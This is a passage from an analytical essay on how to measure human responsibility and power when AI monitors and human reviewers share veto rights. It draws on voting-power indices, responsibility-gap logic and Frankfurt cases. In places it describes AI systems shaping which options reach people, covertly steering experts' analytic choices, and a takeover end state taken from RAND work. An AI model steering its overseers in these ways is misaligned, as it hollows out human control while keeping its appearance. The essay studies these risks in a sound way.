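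Suppose a reviewer vetoes a deletion and believes that the monitor will veto it with probability $p$. The veto raises the chance of a stop from $p$ to 1. It is also certain to be a cause of the stop, while approving could not be one. The reviewer's degree of responsibility is therefore $(1 - p) + \alpha$, or $0.2 + \alpha$ when $p = 0.8$. The term $1 - p$ is the increase in the chance of a stop, which is zero if the reviewer is certain the monitor will veto. The term $\alpha$ is credit for causing the stop, and the monitor doesn't affect it. Beckers gives no value for $\alpha$, so whoever chooses it decides how far redundancy lowers the reviewer's score. The score can exceed 1, so it can't be read as a share of responsibility.

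### When no one could have saved the fish

In *Anticipating Responsibility in Multiagent Planning*, Parker, Grandi and Lorini (2023) separate the powers that Braham and van Hees's measure combines. An agent is actively responsible for an outcome if its actions guaranteed it whatever the others did. It is passively responsible if it could have prevented the outcome, given what the others did. Contributive responsibility is again the NESS test. No agent is responsible in any of these senses for an inevitable outcome.

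| Case | Active? | Passive? | Contributive? | Braham and van Hees's measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human and monitor both veto | yes | no | yes | 1/2 each |
| Manager and AI both give a required signature | no | yes | yes | 1/2 each |
| Only the human vetoes (human's entries) | yes | yes | yes | 1 |
| Three walkers lift a trunk that needs two | no | no | yes | 1/3 each |

Parker and colleagues prove that every outcome that was not inevitable has at least one contributor. Everybody's actions together guarantee the outcome. If we remove one agent at a time, the guarantee fails at some point, and the agent just removed was necessary to the set. The proof doesn't establish that the contributor is human.

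They also derive a rule for planning. Each agent should avoid any plan that might leave it passively responsible for a bad outcome. If all the agents manage this, the bad outcome happens only if it was inevitable, even if they cannot communicate. Under this rule, a reviewer must not approve a dangerous deletion hoping that the monitor will catch it, because the monitor might approve it too. The model contains no probabilities, so the rule applies even if the monitor catches 99.9% of dangerous deletions.

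*Higher-Order Responsibility* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) starts from a stricter definition, under which an agent is responsible only if it could have prevented the outcome no matter what the others did. Suppose 15 kilograms of a pollutant will kill the fish in a river, and each of two factories has 20 kilograms. They decide at the same time, and both dump it. Neither factory could have guaranteed the fish's survival, because the other might have dumped anyway, so neither is responsible for the deaths. Jiang and Naumov call this a responsibility gap. Both factories count as contributors under the NESS test, so the gap comes from requiring that an agent could have prevented the outcome.

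The gap shrinks if the factories decide in turn and factory B sees what factory A has done. If A holds back and B dumps, B is responsible, because B could have saved the fish. If A dumps, there is still a gap. But A could have avoided that gap by holding back, because then either the fish would have lived or B would have been responsible for their death. Jiang and Naumov therefore call A second-order responsible. In their other example, a conference chair is second-order responsible when nobody reviews a submitted paper because the chair assigned no reviewer.

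With a third factory, there can be a gap at the second order too, and the next step is to look for an agent who could have prevented that gap. Jiang and Naumov prove that if $n$ agents each act once, in a fixed order and knowing the earlier choices, someone is responsible at order $n$ or lower, provided that some combination of choices would have avoided the bad outcome. The main alternative is to blame the smallest group that could have prevented the outcome. Jiang and Naumov object that this spreads responsibility among the group's members and can create a "circle of blame".

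The same reasoning applies to a designer who installs a redundant check. Suppose a customer is entitled to have some records deleted, so the bad outcome is a refusal. If there is only one reviewer, that reviewer is responsible for a wrongful refusal. The designer then adds a monitor with its own veto, and neither check has access to the other's verdict. Neither can guarantee that the request will go through, so if both refuse it, nobody is responsible for the refusal. The designer is second-order responsible for this gap, because leaving the monitor out would have avoided it.

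If the monitor sees the reviewer's verdict first, it is responsible whenever it refuses a request the reviewer approved. If the reviewer refuses, there is still a gap, but the reviewer is now second-order responsible along with the designer, because approving the request would have made the monitor responsible for any refusal. The drawback of this arrangement is that the monitor may start to copy the reviewer's verdict.

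When both checks let a dangerous deletion through, there is no responsibility gap, since either could have stopped it. A redundant veto therefore leaves responsibility clear when harm gets through but unclear when the checks refuse something harmless. The reverse is true if either of two approvers can release an action alone, and a harmful release then has the same structure as the case of the two factories.

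The designer controlled whether anyone would have to answer for the refusal. The designer's responsibility is different from control over the refusal itself, because the reviewer would still have turned the customer down without the monitor.

### Does contribution come in degrees?

The measures above assume that one agent can contribute more than another. One argument for this is based on responsibility. If responsibility is proportional to causal contribution, a polluter's contribution shouldn't fall merely because another polluter joins in. Otherwise, polluters could reduce their responsibility by recruiting others. And if it takes ten units of poison to kill the fish, a company that dumps nine units should count as contributing more than a company that dumps the tenth, although both were necessary.

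Both requirements favour grading a cause by how close it comes to being sufficient rather than necessary. On such a scale, a reviewer who vetoes gets full credit however many monitors also veto. Braham and van Hees's measure fails the requirement that extra vetoes not reduce an agent's credit, because each agent's contribution falls from 1/2 to 1/4 when two more agents veto. But scores on the sufficiency scale are not shares of credit, since two vetoers would have a total of 2. The scale also leaves out whether the agent could have prevented the outcome, which has to be considered separately when judging responsibility.

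Carolina Sartorio doubts that there is a general way to choose between the two scales. In *Degrees of Token Causality*, Illari, Lagnado and Kleinberg recount her comparison of two assassins whose bullets were each sufficient to kill with two whose bullets were both necessary. Each assassin in the first pair contributes more if we measure by sufficiency, but each in the second pair contributes more if we measure by necessity. The two vetoes are like the first pair, and the two signatures are like the second.

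Baron, Beebee and colleagues (2025) conclude in *How Much Did Each of the Authors of This Paper Causally Contribute* that we should give up the idea that causation comes in degrees. Their first argument, which they call cutting out the middleman, is that we don't need the idea. Whatever makes one thing "more of a cause" than another, such as being closer to necessary, can explain the difference in responsibility directly. If one company polluted a lake heavily with its waste and another added a single drop, the first caused more pollution, and we need not add that it was more of a cause.

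Their second argument is that no single ranking could do the work. They imagine that one author of their paper had the idea without which it would not exist, another put in most of the hours, and a third wrote most of the words. Each fact matters for something, such as who deserves thanks or who should do the revisions. To combine such facts into one ranking, Baron and colleagues would require four things:

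- The method must work for any set of underlying rankings.
- If one cause ranks above another on every dimension, it must rank above it overall.
- The order of two causes must not depend on a third.
- No single dimension may always decide.

Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950, for the case of combining voters' preferences, that no method can meet all four.

The theorem applies only when there are at least three candidates, though. If we only ask whether the humans as a bloc contributed more than the AI, a majority vote among the dimensions meets every condition. That vote would show which side contributed more but not by how much, so it would not give a human share.

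Illari and colleagues, who are due to present their defence of degrees of causation at a 2026 philosophy of science conference, reply that degrees can be useful even if there is no unique way to measure them. Nutrition researchers score diets in several conflicting ways and still agree that a poor diet causes chronic disease. A person with diabetes whose blood sugar drops may be able to list a dozen causes, including yesterday's exercise and this morning's insulin and breakfast, but to prevent the next drop they need to know which mattered most. Illari and colleagues also cite psychological experiments in which people grade causes consistently. But they agree with their opponents that degrees of causation cannot determine degrees of moral responsibility.

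In the example of 1,000 actions, the human's veto was sufficient for 50 of the 60 stops, or 83%, and pivotal for 10, or 17%. Braham and van Hees's measure gives 50%, the average of the two, because with one human and one monitor it assigns an agent 1 if its choice was both sufficient and pivotal, 1/2 if it was only one of these, and 0 otherwise. If a company publishes only the 50%, readers can't tell whether its reviewer catches most of the bad deletions alongside an equally good monitor or catches only half of them with no help.

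## Power to decide and the human share before anyone acts

A company that is still designing an approval process can calculate how much power the rules will give each participant before there are any vetoes to score. It lists every combination of choices that could occur and counts those in which the participant would be pivotal. Scholars of voting developed this method for parliaments and councils. Braham and van Hees's measure applies a similar count to a single event that has already happened, whereas the voting measures cover a whole class of decisions in advance and so don't use anyone's actual choices.

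Suppose two human reviewers and an AI monitor can each veto any deletion an AI agent proposes, so a deletion goes ahead only if all three approve it. There are four possible combinations of choices by the second reviewer and the monitor, and the first reviewer is pivotal only in the one where both approve.

| Second reviewer | Monitor | Is the first reviewer pivotal? |
|---|---|---|
| approves | approves | yes |
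| approves | vetoes | no |
| vetoes | approves | no |
| vetoes | vetoes | no |

A swing for an agent is a combination of the other agents' choices that makes that agent pivotal. The rule treats all three agents alike, so each has one swing among the four possible combinations.

### Two ways to weigh a swing

The Penrose–Banzhaf index is the proportion of configurations that are swings. If there are $n$ agents and agent $i$ has $\eta_i$ swings, the index is

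$$B_i = \frac{\eta_i}{2^{n-1}},$$

which is 1/4 for each agent in the example. This is the probability of being pivotal if the others decide independently and are as likely to veto as to approve. Lionel Penrose devised the index in 1946, and John Banzhaf rediscovered it two decades later.

Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik proposed a different index in 1954. Imagine that the agents approve one at a time in a random order, and see whose approval settles the matter. Here it is always the last, and each agent comes last in two of the six possible orders, so each scores 1/3. The general formula is

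$$\phi_i = \sum_{C} \frac{|C|!\,(n-|C|-1)!}{n!},$$

where the sum runs over agent $i$'s swings and $C$ is the set of other agents who approve in each.

The Shapley–Shubik scores always add up to 1. The Banzhaf scores add up to 3/4 here, but dividing each by the total also gives 1/3. When every agent has the same veto, any measure that treats identical agents alike and has scores adding up to 1 must give each agent $1/n$. The human share is then the proportion of veto-holders who are human, which a company can calculate without an index.

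The indices diverge when the agents have unequal powers, and the choice of index can determine whether the human has most of the power. In the earlier committee, the human reviewer can block an action alone, and any three of the four monitors can block it together. The reviewer has 11/23 of the total Banzhaf power, or 48%, the same share as under Braham and van Hees's measure. The reviewer's Shapley–Shubik share is 60%, because that index gives equal weight to each possible number of objecting monitors, from zero to four, and the reviewer is pivotal for three of those five numbers.

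The sociologist James Coleman gave a reason to distrust the second figure. Leech (2002), in *The Use of Coleman's Power Indices to Inform the Choice of Voting*, recounts his objection that the Shapley–Shubik index comes from a theory of bargaining in which the winners divide a fixed prize. Most collective decisions have no prize to divide. For example, if the company keeps its records, the reviewers and the monitor don't each receive a third of them. Coleman also saw no need for the members' powers to add up to a constant, and without that requirement there is little reason to look for a human share of power.

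### Stopping an action and getting one through

Coleman (1968), in *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act*, separated the power to prevent an action from the power to initiate one. Let $\omega$ be the number of configurations, out of $2^n$, in which the action goes ahead. The two powers are

$$P_i = \frac{\eta_i}{\omega}, \qquad I_i = \frac{\eta_i}{2^n - \omega}.$$

The first is the proportion of approved actions that agent $i$ could have stopped by switching sides. The second is the proportion of stopped actions that the agent could have caused to be approved in the same way.

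In the example, the deletion goes ahead in only one of the eight configurations, the one where everybody approves. Either reviewer could stop it there by objecting, so each has a power to prevent of 1. The other seven configurations stop the deletion, and a given reviewer could reverse the result in only one of them, where nobody else objects, so each reviewer's power to initiate is 1/7. The United States is in a similar position at the International Monetary Fund, where, as Leech notes, the voting weights guarantee it a veto over certain decisions but not the power to pass them on its own.

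These two numbers describe a safety reviewer better than the Banzhaf index does. With ten veto-holders, each has a Banzhaf index of only 1/512, but each can still stop every deletion, so each one's power to prevent remains 1.

Extra vetoes reduce Coleman's third measure, the power of the whole body to act, $A = \omega/2^n$, which is 1/8 with three veto-holders and 1/16 with four. Coleman found that the original structure of the United Nations Security Council had nearly immobilised it, and that enlarging the Council reduced its power to act further. A company might welcome this effect for deletions, but it would be less willing to require the same four veto-holders to agree before anyone could restore a hospital's computers.

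If all three agents must instead approve a stop before it takes effect, any one of them can let the deletion through. An agent is pivotal when both of the others want to stop the deletion, which is again one configuration in four, so the Banzhaf index is still 1/4. If the agents call for a stop one at a time, the last call decides the outcome, so the Shapley–Shubik index is still 1/3. Both indices measure how often an agent is pivotal but ignore which way the others vote in those cases.

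| For each of the three agents | Any one can stop the deletion | All three must approve a stop |
|---|---|---|
| Penrose–Banzhaf index | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Shapley–Shubik index | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Power to prevent the deletion | 1 | 1/7 |
| Power to initiate the deletion | 1/7 | 1 |
| Pivotal for the stop if all three object? | no | yes |
| Degree of responsibility if all three object | 1/3 | 1 |

Credit after the event differs between the rules, because one objection is enough under the first and all three are necessary under the second. Coleman's powers differ too, because they simply change places. Leech shows why the Banzhaf index misses the change, which is that it is the harmonic mean of the other two:

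$$\frac{1}{B_i} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{P_i} + \frac{1}{I_i}\right).$$

The values 1 and 1/7 give 1/4 in either order, so a person who can stop everything gets the same score as one who can stop almost nothing.

### Counting people or counting sides

With two reviewers and one monitor, the human share is 2/3. If the two reviewers form a bloc, there are only two decision-makers, each with a veto, and the share falls to 1/2. If the company hires a third reviewer and counts everyone separately, it rises to 3/4. The Shapley–Shubik index and the normalized Banzhaf index (scaled to sum to 1) both give these figures.

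Yet people as a group have the same power with two reviewers as with three. They can stop any deletion, but they can't get one through unless the monitor approves. The monitor approves in half of all configurations, however many reviewers there are, and the outcome is then up to the humans. Adding the third reviewer raises the human share only because it makes the monitor pivotal less often. The monitor is pivotal when every human approves, and if each human vetoes half the time, this happens in 1/4 of configurations with two reviewers and 1/8 with three.

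To give people more power as a group, the company could let the two reviewers overrule the monitor when they agree. A deletion would then go ahead whenever both approved it, and the monitor would have no swings at all. The human share would be 1. (The monitor's warning might still make the reviewers think again, but no index would register that.)

Merging the reviewers is justified when one decision in effect determines both votes. *The Blocker Postulates for Measures of Voting Power* (Abizadeh and Vetta, 2022) models a bloc as several members who give their votes to a lead member and have no power of their own afterwards. This model fits two employees who follow the same manager's instructions, but not two reviewers who look for different problems. Merging those reviewers removes every configuration in which only one objects, and those disagreements are the reason for having two reviewers.

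Merging independent reviewers can also be justified if the aim is to compare the combined power of the humans with that of the machines, but then the machines have to be merged as well. Suppose there are two reviewers and two copies of the same monitor, all with vetoes. If all four are counted separately, the human share is 1/2. Merging only the monitors raises it to 2/3, merging only the reviewers lowers it to 1/3, and merging both pairs brings it back to 1/2. A company that is free to choose what to merge could therefore report any of these figures without changing the system.

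Forming a bloc can also be a real change in the rules. Suppose three reviewers stop casting separate vetoes and instead vote by majority on whether to cast a single one. In Coleman's 1973 model, which Leech describes, a member's power is their power within the institution multiplied by the institution's power outside it. A reviewer is pivotal on the panel when the other two disagree, which has probability 1/2, and the panel is pivotal when the monitor approves, which also has probability 1/2. The reviewer's Banzhaf index is therefore 1/4, compared with 1/8 with separate vetoes.

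It has doubled even though no reviewer can now stop a deletion alone. Coleman's power to prevent falls from 1 to 1/2, because a reviewer can no longer block a deletion that both colleagues approve. The power to initiate rises from 1/15 to 1/6. If the company is worried about a dangerous deletion that only one reviewer notices, the panel is worse than the earlier arrangement.

### Power without being decisive

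The indices so far give an agent nothing for a configuration in which it isn't pivotal. Abizadeh and Vetta (2024), in *A recursive measure of voting power that satisfies reasonable postulates*, allow for partial credit. Their Recursive Measure starts by scoring an agent $i$ in a single configuration $S$:

- The score $\alpha_i(S)$ is 1 if the agent is pivotal.
- It is 0 if the agent voted for the outcome that lost.
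- Otherwise, we remove one vote from the winning side in every way that leaves the outcome the same, and take the average of the agent's scores in the resulting configurations.

The last step repeats until the agent becomes pivotal or ends up on the losing side. Suppose all three agents veto a deletion. If we withdraw vetoes at random until one remains, each agent has a 1/3 chance of holding it, so each scores 1/3. If only two agents veto, each of them scores 1/2. These scores happen to match the degrees of responsibility from Chockler and Halpern's formula.

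The voting power of an agent is its average score over all configurations. A reviewer scores 1 when everyone approves and 1 as the sole objector, 1/2 in each of two configurations with one other objector, 1/3 when everyone objects, and 0 in the other three. The average is

$$\frac{1}{8}\left(1 + 1 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3}\right) = \frac{5}{12}.$$

The match with degree of responsibility doesn't hold for other rules. In the election that ends 11 to 0, six votes are enough, so the random withdrawal of votes stops at 6 to 5. Each voter's score is the chance of being among the remaining six, which is 6/11, far more than the degree of responsibility of 1/6.

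*How Much Power Does a Voter Have?*, a blog post based on an article by Arash Abizadeh, argues that members of a permanent minority have less voting power than others even if their votes carry equal weight. The Recursive Measure captures this because it gives voters partial credit for outcomes they help to bring about together, and a permanent minority is rarely on the winning side.

This measure can be badly misleading about human control. Suppose a person and two AI models decide by majority, and the two models always agree. The person can never change the result. If all three vote the same way, any two votes would have been enough, and the person scores 2/3. If the person disagrees with the models, the score is 0. On average, someone who disagrees half the time scores 1/3, and someone who always agrees scores 2/3. That may be reasonable as an account of who contributed to the result, but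 as a measure of power it ranks the person who always agrees higher, even though neither person could have changed any result.

The measure doesn't determine how to count people either. Three identical veto-holders have the same score, so counting the reviewers separately still gives a human share of 2/3, and merging them gives 1/2.

### What a veto should be worth

Abizadeh and Vetta use vetoes to compare measures of voting power. They propose conditions, called blocker postulates, that any reasonable measure should meet when some agents can veto an outcome.

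One pair concerns blocs. Under the strong version, a group that contains a veto-holder should not have more power as a bloc than its members had in total before they joined. Members of a bloc lose the freedom to vote separately, and when one of them already has a veto, the others add nothing to the group's ability to block a decision. The weak version applies only if every member has a veto. Three reviewers who share the process with one monitor have a Banzhaf index of 1/8 each, or 3/8 in total, but 1/2 as a bloc, so the index fails even the weak version. With two reviewers, the total and the bloc's power are both 1/2, so there is no violation.

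Another pair of conditions sets a minimum for the power of agents with a veto. Suppose an action needs the approval of three agents and each can veto it. Together they have the same power as a dictator, someone whose vote alone decides everything, so each should have at least a third of a dictator's power, which all the measures set at 1. The Banzhaf index gives each agent 1/4, which is below the minimum. The Shapley–Shubik index gives 1/3, and the Recursive Measure gives 5/12. The strong version extends the minimum to groups in which only some members have a veto.

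The last postulate is that adding a veto-holder, with nothing else changed, should not alter the existing approvers' relative power to get things through. Suppose an action needs approval from a manager and at least one of two AI approvers. The Shapley–Shubik index gives the manager 2/3 and each AI approver 1/6, a ratio of 4 to 1. If the company also gives a safety officer a veto, the manager's score becomes 5/12 and each AI approver's becomes 1/12, a ratio of 5 to 1, although nothing about the new veto favours the manager. The Banzhaf ratio is 3 to 1 in both cases.

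| Postulate | Penrose–Banzhaf | Shapley–Shubik | Recursive Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocs of veto-holders (weak) | fails | meets | meets |
| Blocs with at least one veto-holder (strong) | fails | fails | meets |
| Minimum power, all members have vetoes (weak) | fails | meets | meets |
| Minimum power, some members have vetoes (strong) | fails | meets | meets |
| Added veto-holder | meets | fails | meets |

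Abizadeh and Vetta conclude that this makes the Recursive Measure more plausible than its rivals. A defender of the Banzhaf index could reply that the index is a probability, and that three people's chances of being pivotal don't add up to the group's chance. On that reading, the failure concerning blocs shows that the scores shouldn't be added. This matters for anyone calculating a human share, because the usual first step is to add up the humans' scores.

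### RAND's decisive coalitions

*A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026), written for the American research organisation RAND, tracks the groups that can determine an outcome instead of giving each agent a score. The basic idea comes from the economist Kenneth Arrow, who introduced decisive coalitions into the mathematical study of collective choice (Holliday and Pacuit, 2020, *Arrow's decisive coalitions*). A coalition is decisive for one option over another if the whole group chooses the first whenever every member of the coalition prefers it. A decisive coalition is minimal if removing any member would make it no longer decisive.

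Moon and Boudreaux propose three metrics: how the decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them. It is best to make separate lists of the coalitions that can stop the deletion and those that can release it. Let $H_1$, $H_2$ and $H_3$ be human reviewers and $M$ the monitor.

| Process | Minimal coalitions that can stop a deletion | Minimal coalition that can release it |
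|---|---|---|
| Two reviewers | $\{H_1\}$, $\{H_2\}$ | $\{H_1, H_2\}$ |
| Two reviewers and a monitor | $\{H_1\}$, $\{H_2\}$, $\{M\}$ | $\{H_1, H_2, M\}$ |
| Three reviewers and a monitor | $\{H_1\}$, $\{H_2\}$, $\{H_3\}$, $\{M\}$ | $\{H_1, H_2, H_3, M\}$ |
| Monitor decides alone | $\{M\}$ | $\{M\}$ |

Adding the monitor leaves the two reviewers' power to stop a deletion unchanged, but they can no longer release one by themselves. The lists show this directly, but the fall in the human share from 1 to 2/3 doesn't show which power the people have lost.

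The metrics handle a third human veto less well. Each minimal coalition for stopping still has one member, but three of the four are now human, up from two of three. Among all decisive coalitions for stopping, minimal or not, the share made up entirely of humans rises from three of seven to seven of fifteen. Like the indices, the metrics therefore record a larger human presence, although the humans together can do nothing new. If the reviewers form a bloc, half of the minimal coalitions for stopping are human, however many reviewers there are.

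In the model, people can lose power in three ways. In disenfranchisement, fewer humans take part in decisions, for example because a company removes both reviewers. In AI enfranchisement, AI systems join the groups that decide, as the monitor did. In agenda control, an AI shapes the options that reach people. If the agent only ever proposes deleting the records, never archiving them, the reviewers keep all their vetoes and every coalition in the table stays the same. Detecting this would require a model that includes the missing option.

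Influence over how people judge the options is just as hard to see in the rules. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 experts in causal inference to analyse data with an AI coding agent and make a policy recommendation. For each of several decisions, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour, without the participants' knowledge. On the analytical decisions, they chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Only 15% mentioned the agent when they later explained their choices. The experts had the final say, so every voting index would give them a power of 1 and the agent 0. Yet reversing the agent's preference changed the probability of choosing a given option by 72 percentage points.

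The model's end state is a single minimal coalition that is decisive for every choice. In a yes/no decision, that coalition can have only one member, because if two members disagreed, one side would still prevail without the other member. The last row of the table is such a case. The structure is the same if the member is a human with absolute power, so an auditor also has to check who it is. RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), an interview with Boudreaux, describes an end state with AI systems in control. He expects that state to be hard to reverse because the systems would have to agree to give power back, people might have lost the skills to use it, and removing AI from so many institutions would be costly.

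Moon and Boudreaux suggest minimum requirements for human presence in decisive coalitions in high-stakes fields such as military operations. A rule that every decisive coalition must include a human, whether it releases or blocks an action, would forbid the monitor's veto, since $\{M\}$ can stop a deletion with no human involved. If the rule covered only coalitions that can release an action, the monitor could still serve as a safeguard and the AI systems could not delete anything by themselves. However, a manager who signs everything would also satisfy this narrower rule.

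### Equal weights for unequal events

The main objection to voting indices is that they don't depend on who actually refuses anything. In the earlier example of 1,000 proposed actions, the monitor vetoed 50, so the reviewer was pivotal for the other 950. With one reviewer and one monitor, the Banzhaf index is 1/2 for each, and it would still be 1/2 if the reviewer had approved all 1,000 actions without reading them.

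The equal weights also make the index 1/4 for each of three reviewers, whether any one of them can stop a deletion or all three must object to stop it. Suppose each reviewer objects to 5% of proposals, independently of the others. If one objection is enough, a reviewer is pivotal when both others approve, which happens about 90% of the time. If all three must object, a reviewer is pivotal only when both others object, which happens 0.25% of the time.

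The usual defence is that power is a property of the rules, not of how people behave under them. For example, a reviewer who has approved every request for a year may still be able to stop the next one. Leech explains that the equal probabilities reflect each member's right to vote either way, not a prediction that people vote at random. Coleman likewise held that an analysis of the power the rules give can't predict behaviour by itself but is a useful input to such predictions.

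This defence works well for comparing designs, but less well when a company reports the result as evidence of human oversight, because that claim is partly about whether anyone uses the power to decide.

One can keep the structure of the index and change the weights. In Abizadeh and Vetta's general formula, a measure of power is

$$\Psi_i = \sum_{S} \alpha_i(S)\,\gamma(S),$$

where $\alpha_i(S)$ is the agent's score in configuration $S$ and $\gamma(S)$ is the weight of that configuration. Replacing the equal weights with actual probabilities gives the power the agent has in practice. Laruelle and Valenciano, in *A critical reappraisal of some voting power paradoxes*, also combine the rule with voters' behaviour, and they measure success separately from decisiveness. Success means getting the outcome one voted for. The person who always goes along with two AI models in a majority vote is successful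 every time and never decisive.

The rule and the behaviour aren't always easy to separate. Suppose the second reviewer always copies the monitor. The first reviewer is then pivotal whenever the monitor approves, so the chance of being pivotal rises from 1/4 to 1/2 if the monitor approves half the time. A defender of the index would count the copying as behaviour and leave it out. But if the company's software shows the monitor's verdict before the reviewer decides, and allows ten seconds per request, the copying is at least partly a product of the design.

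## Whether control requires that things could have gone otherwise

The but-for test and the voting indices both assume that control requires alternatives. Philosophers long made a similar assumption about moral responsibility. Frankfurt (1969), in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, called it the principle of alternate possibilities, which holds that a person is morally responsible for an act only if they could have done otherwise. He argued that the principle is false, using a case in which someone acts on their own, but a backup would have forced the same act if they hadn't. If he is right, and if responsibility requires some kind of control, then there is a kind of control that a backup doesn't take away.

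### The intervener who never steps in

The case involves two men, Jones and Black, and the argument runs as follows:

1. Black wants Jones to perform a certain act, and watches him as he makes up his mind.
2. If Jones were about to decide against the act, Black would make him decide on it and perform it.
3. So Jones cannot do otherwise.
4. Jones decides on the act for his own reasons and performs it. Black does nothing, and everything happens as it would have without him.
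5. A fact that plays no part in why someone acted cannot excuse them.
6. So Jones is as responsible as he would have been without Black, although he could not have done otherwise.

An earlier version of the case used a severe threat, but Jones could have defied it. Frankfurt therefore lets readers choose Black's method, whether hypnosis, a potion or direct manipulation of the brain. He adds that a suitably programmed machine could take Black's place.

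Let $J = 1$ if Jones decides on the act by himself, $B = 1$ if Black steps in, and $D = 1$ if Jones performs the act. Then

$$B = 1 - J, \qquad D = \max(J, B),$$

and $D$ is 1 whatever $J$ is. These are the equations of the driver with a working standby braking system, an example of early preemption. Fischer (2012), in *The Frankfurt-Style Cases*, calls the structure "preemptive overdetermination".

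A reviewer who refuses a deletion that an AI monitor would have blocked anyway is in a similar position to Jones, except that Black would have changed Jones's decision, whereas the monitor determines only what happens to the records. The reviewer is more like the man in John Locke's example who wakes in a room with someone he longs to see and gladly stays, not knowing that the door is locked. He could still have decided to leave and tried the door. In a full Frankfurt case, the AI would have to be able to change the reviewer's decision. Suppose it reads the reviewer's draft comments and, unless they lean towards refusal, shows an argument that always persuades the reviewer to refuse. The reviewer refuses unprompted, and the log records an independent human decision.

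Frankfurt's conclusion is about responsibility. On control, he concedes that which action Jones performs "is not up to him", and that only whether he performs it on his own or because of Black is up to him. Frankfurt also proposes a replacement for the principle, under which people are not responsible for an action if they did it *only* because they could not have done otherwise. This suggests a useful distinction between two reviewers who refuse the same deletion and whose records look identical. One has read the file, and the other clicks "refuse" because the monitor is going to block the deletion anyway.

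### Steering a car that can only turn right

The philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza explain Jones's responsibility by distinguishing two kinds of control. In *Precis of My Way*, Fischer (2010) illustrates them with a car that he steers to the right. Unknown to him, the steering is broken in a way that would have sent the car along exactly the same path if he had tried to turn it anywhere else. He has guidance control because he steers the car, but he lacks regulative control, the power to make it go somewhere else. Fischer describes this as controlling the car without having control over its movements.

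The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020) repeats an everyday example from Fischer and Ravizza's 1998 book. Sally steers right in a car with dual controls, the kind driving schools use. Her instructor is happy with that, but would have turned the car right if she had tried any other direction.

An agent has guidance control over an act if the act comes from the agent's own mechanism and that mechanism responds to reasons. A mechanism is a way of reaching decisions, such as ordinary deliberation. To test whether it responds to reasons, we hold it fixed and vary the reasons. Jones's deliberation passes if, with that deliberation left to run, he would recognise good reasons against the act in a suitable range of situations and sometimes act on them. We leave out Black's device because it is a different mechanism. We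 did the same when we held the standby braking system idle, which gave the driver a degree of responsibility of 1. The mechanism must be the agent's own, which excludes people who respond to reasons only because of brainwashing or secret brain stimulation.

Guidance control therefore also depends on counterfactuals, but about what the reviewer would have decided rather than what would have happened to the records. In two cases, it gives the opposite result to the but-for test. An attentive reviewer has guidance control over a refusal even if a monitor would have blocked the deletion anyway. A sole approver who would sign any realistic request is pivotal every time but lacks guidance control, because no reason would lead them to refuse.

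Whether guidance control counts as control is partly a question of terminology. In *Responsibility and Control* (1982), Fischer took Frankfurt's lesson to be that a person can be responsible without having control. He only later distinguished two kinds of control.

It is also unclear whether guidance control extends from a decision to its result. On one view, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adapts from Peter van Inwagen, a person is responsible for a consequence only if they could have prevented it. Suppose Black's device ensures that Jones votes Republican, and Jones does so for his own reasons. On this view, he may be responsible for his vote, but not for the Republican having one more vote, which was certain anyway. William Rowe disagrees. He holds that if you throw a switch that sends a train onto a track where a dog is tied, you are responsible for the dog's death even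 if someone else would have thrown the switch had you not.

That seems a fair judgement about blame. But you could not have saved the dog by leaving the switch alone, just as the reviewer could not have got the records deleted by approving.

### How the device knows, and what remains open

Black can hold back only if he knows in time what Jones will decide. Frankfurt suggests that Jones's face might always twitch before he decides one way and never before he decides the other. Critics including Robert Kane and David Widerker raised a dilemma in response. If such a sign settles what Jones will decide, an earlier event determined his decision, and anyone who thinks determinism excludes responsibility will deny that Jones is responsible. If the sign doesn't settle it, Jones could still decide otherwise after showing it, so he had an alternative.

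In answer to the deterministic half of the dilemma, Fischer at first concludes only that if Jones isn't responsible, his lack of alternatives isn't the reason. He then argues separately that determinism doesn't rule out responsibility in some other way.

Derk Pereboom responds to the other half with the example of Joe, who is inclined to cheat on his taxes and could change his mind only if a strong moral reason occurred to him. If one did, a device would make him choose to cheat. None occurs, and Joe cheats. A moral reason could have occurred to him at any moment, so nothing determined his choice in advance, but he could not have chosen to pay because the device would have acted first. *Rescuing Frankfurt-style cases* (1998), by Alfred Mele and David Robb, uses no sign. Black starts a process in Jones's brain that will produce the decision at a set moment unless Jones reaches it by himself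 at that moment. Critics reply that if Black has blocked every alternative in Jones's brain, it is hard to see how this differs from determining the decision.

The dilemma does little to weaken the case of the reviewer and the monitor, because the monitor can wait for the reviewer's verdict and then block the deletion without predicting anything. Only a system that would change the reviewer's mind needs to predict the verdict, and it can prevent only the approvals it predicts. If it misses one coming approval in twenty, a reviewer who is inclined to approve still has a one in twenty chance of doing so.

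The other main objection is that Jones still has a small alternative. He could have shown the other sign, or he could have been made to act by Black instead of acting *on his own*. Fischer calls such alternatives "flickers of freedom" and thinks they are too slight to matter, because an alternative that grounds Jones's responsibility should be something he could have done voluntarily. An involuntary twitch is not voluntary, and neither is being made to act by Black. Some defenders of the principle answer that the alternative need not be an act, and that it may be enough if it shows that nothing determined Jones's decision.

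The small alternative can matter more for a reviewer than for Jones. If the reviewer approves a deletion and the monitor blocks it, the records stay, but the log records the disagreement. A manager may read it and change the monitor's rules, which would give the reviewer some control over later deletions, though none over this one.

In *Freedom, Foreknowledge, and the Principle of Alternate Possibilities*, Kadri Vihvelin agrees with Frankfurt that determinism is compatible with responsibility, but thinks stories like his should not change anyone's mind. She and others hold that a device that never intervenes leaves a person's general abilities intact, just as someone stranded far from any car still has the ability to drive. Similarly, a reviewer who knows how to recognise a legitimate deletion keeps that ability whatever the monitor does. The ability would be useful if the monitor failed,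 but until then it doesn't get any records deleted.

### Whose reasons the system follows

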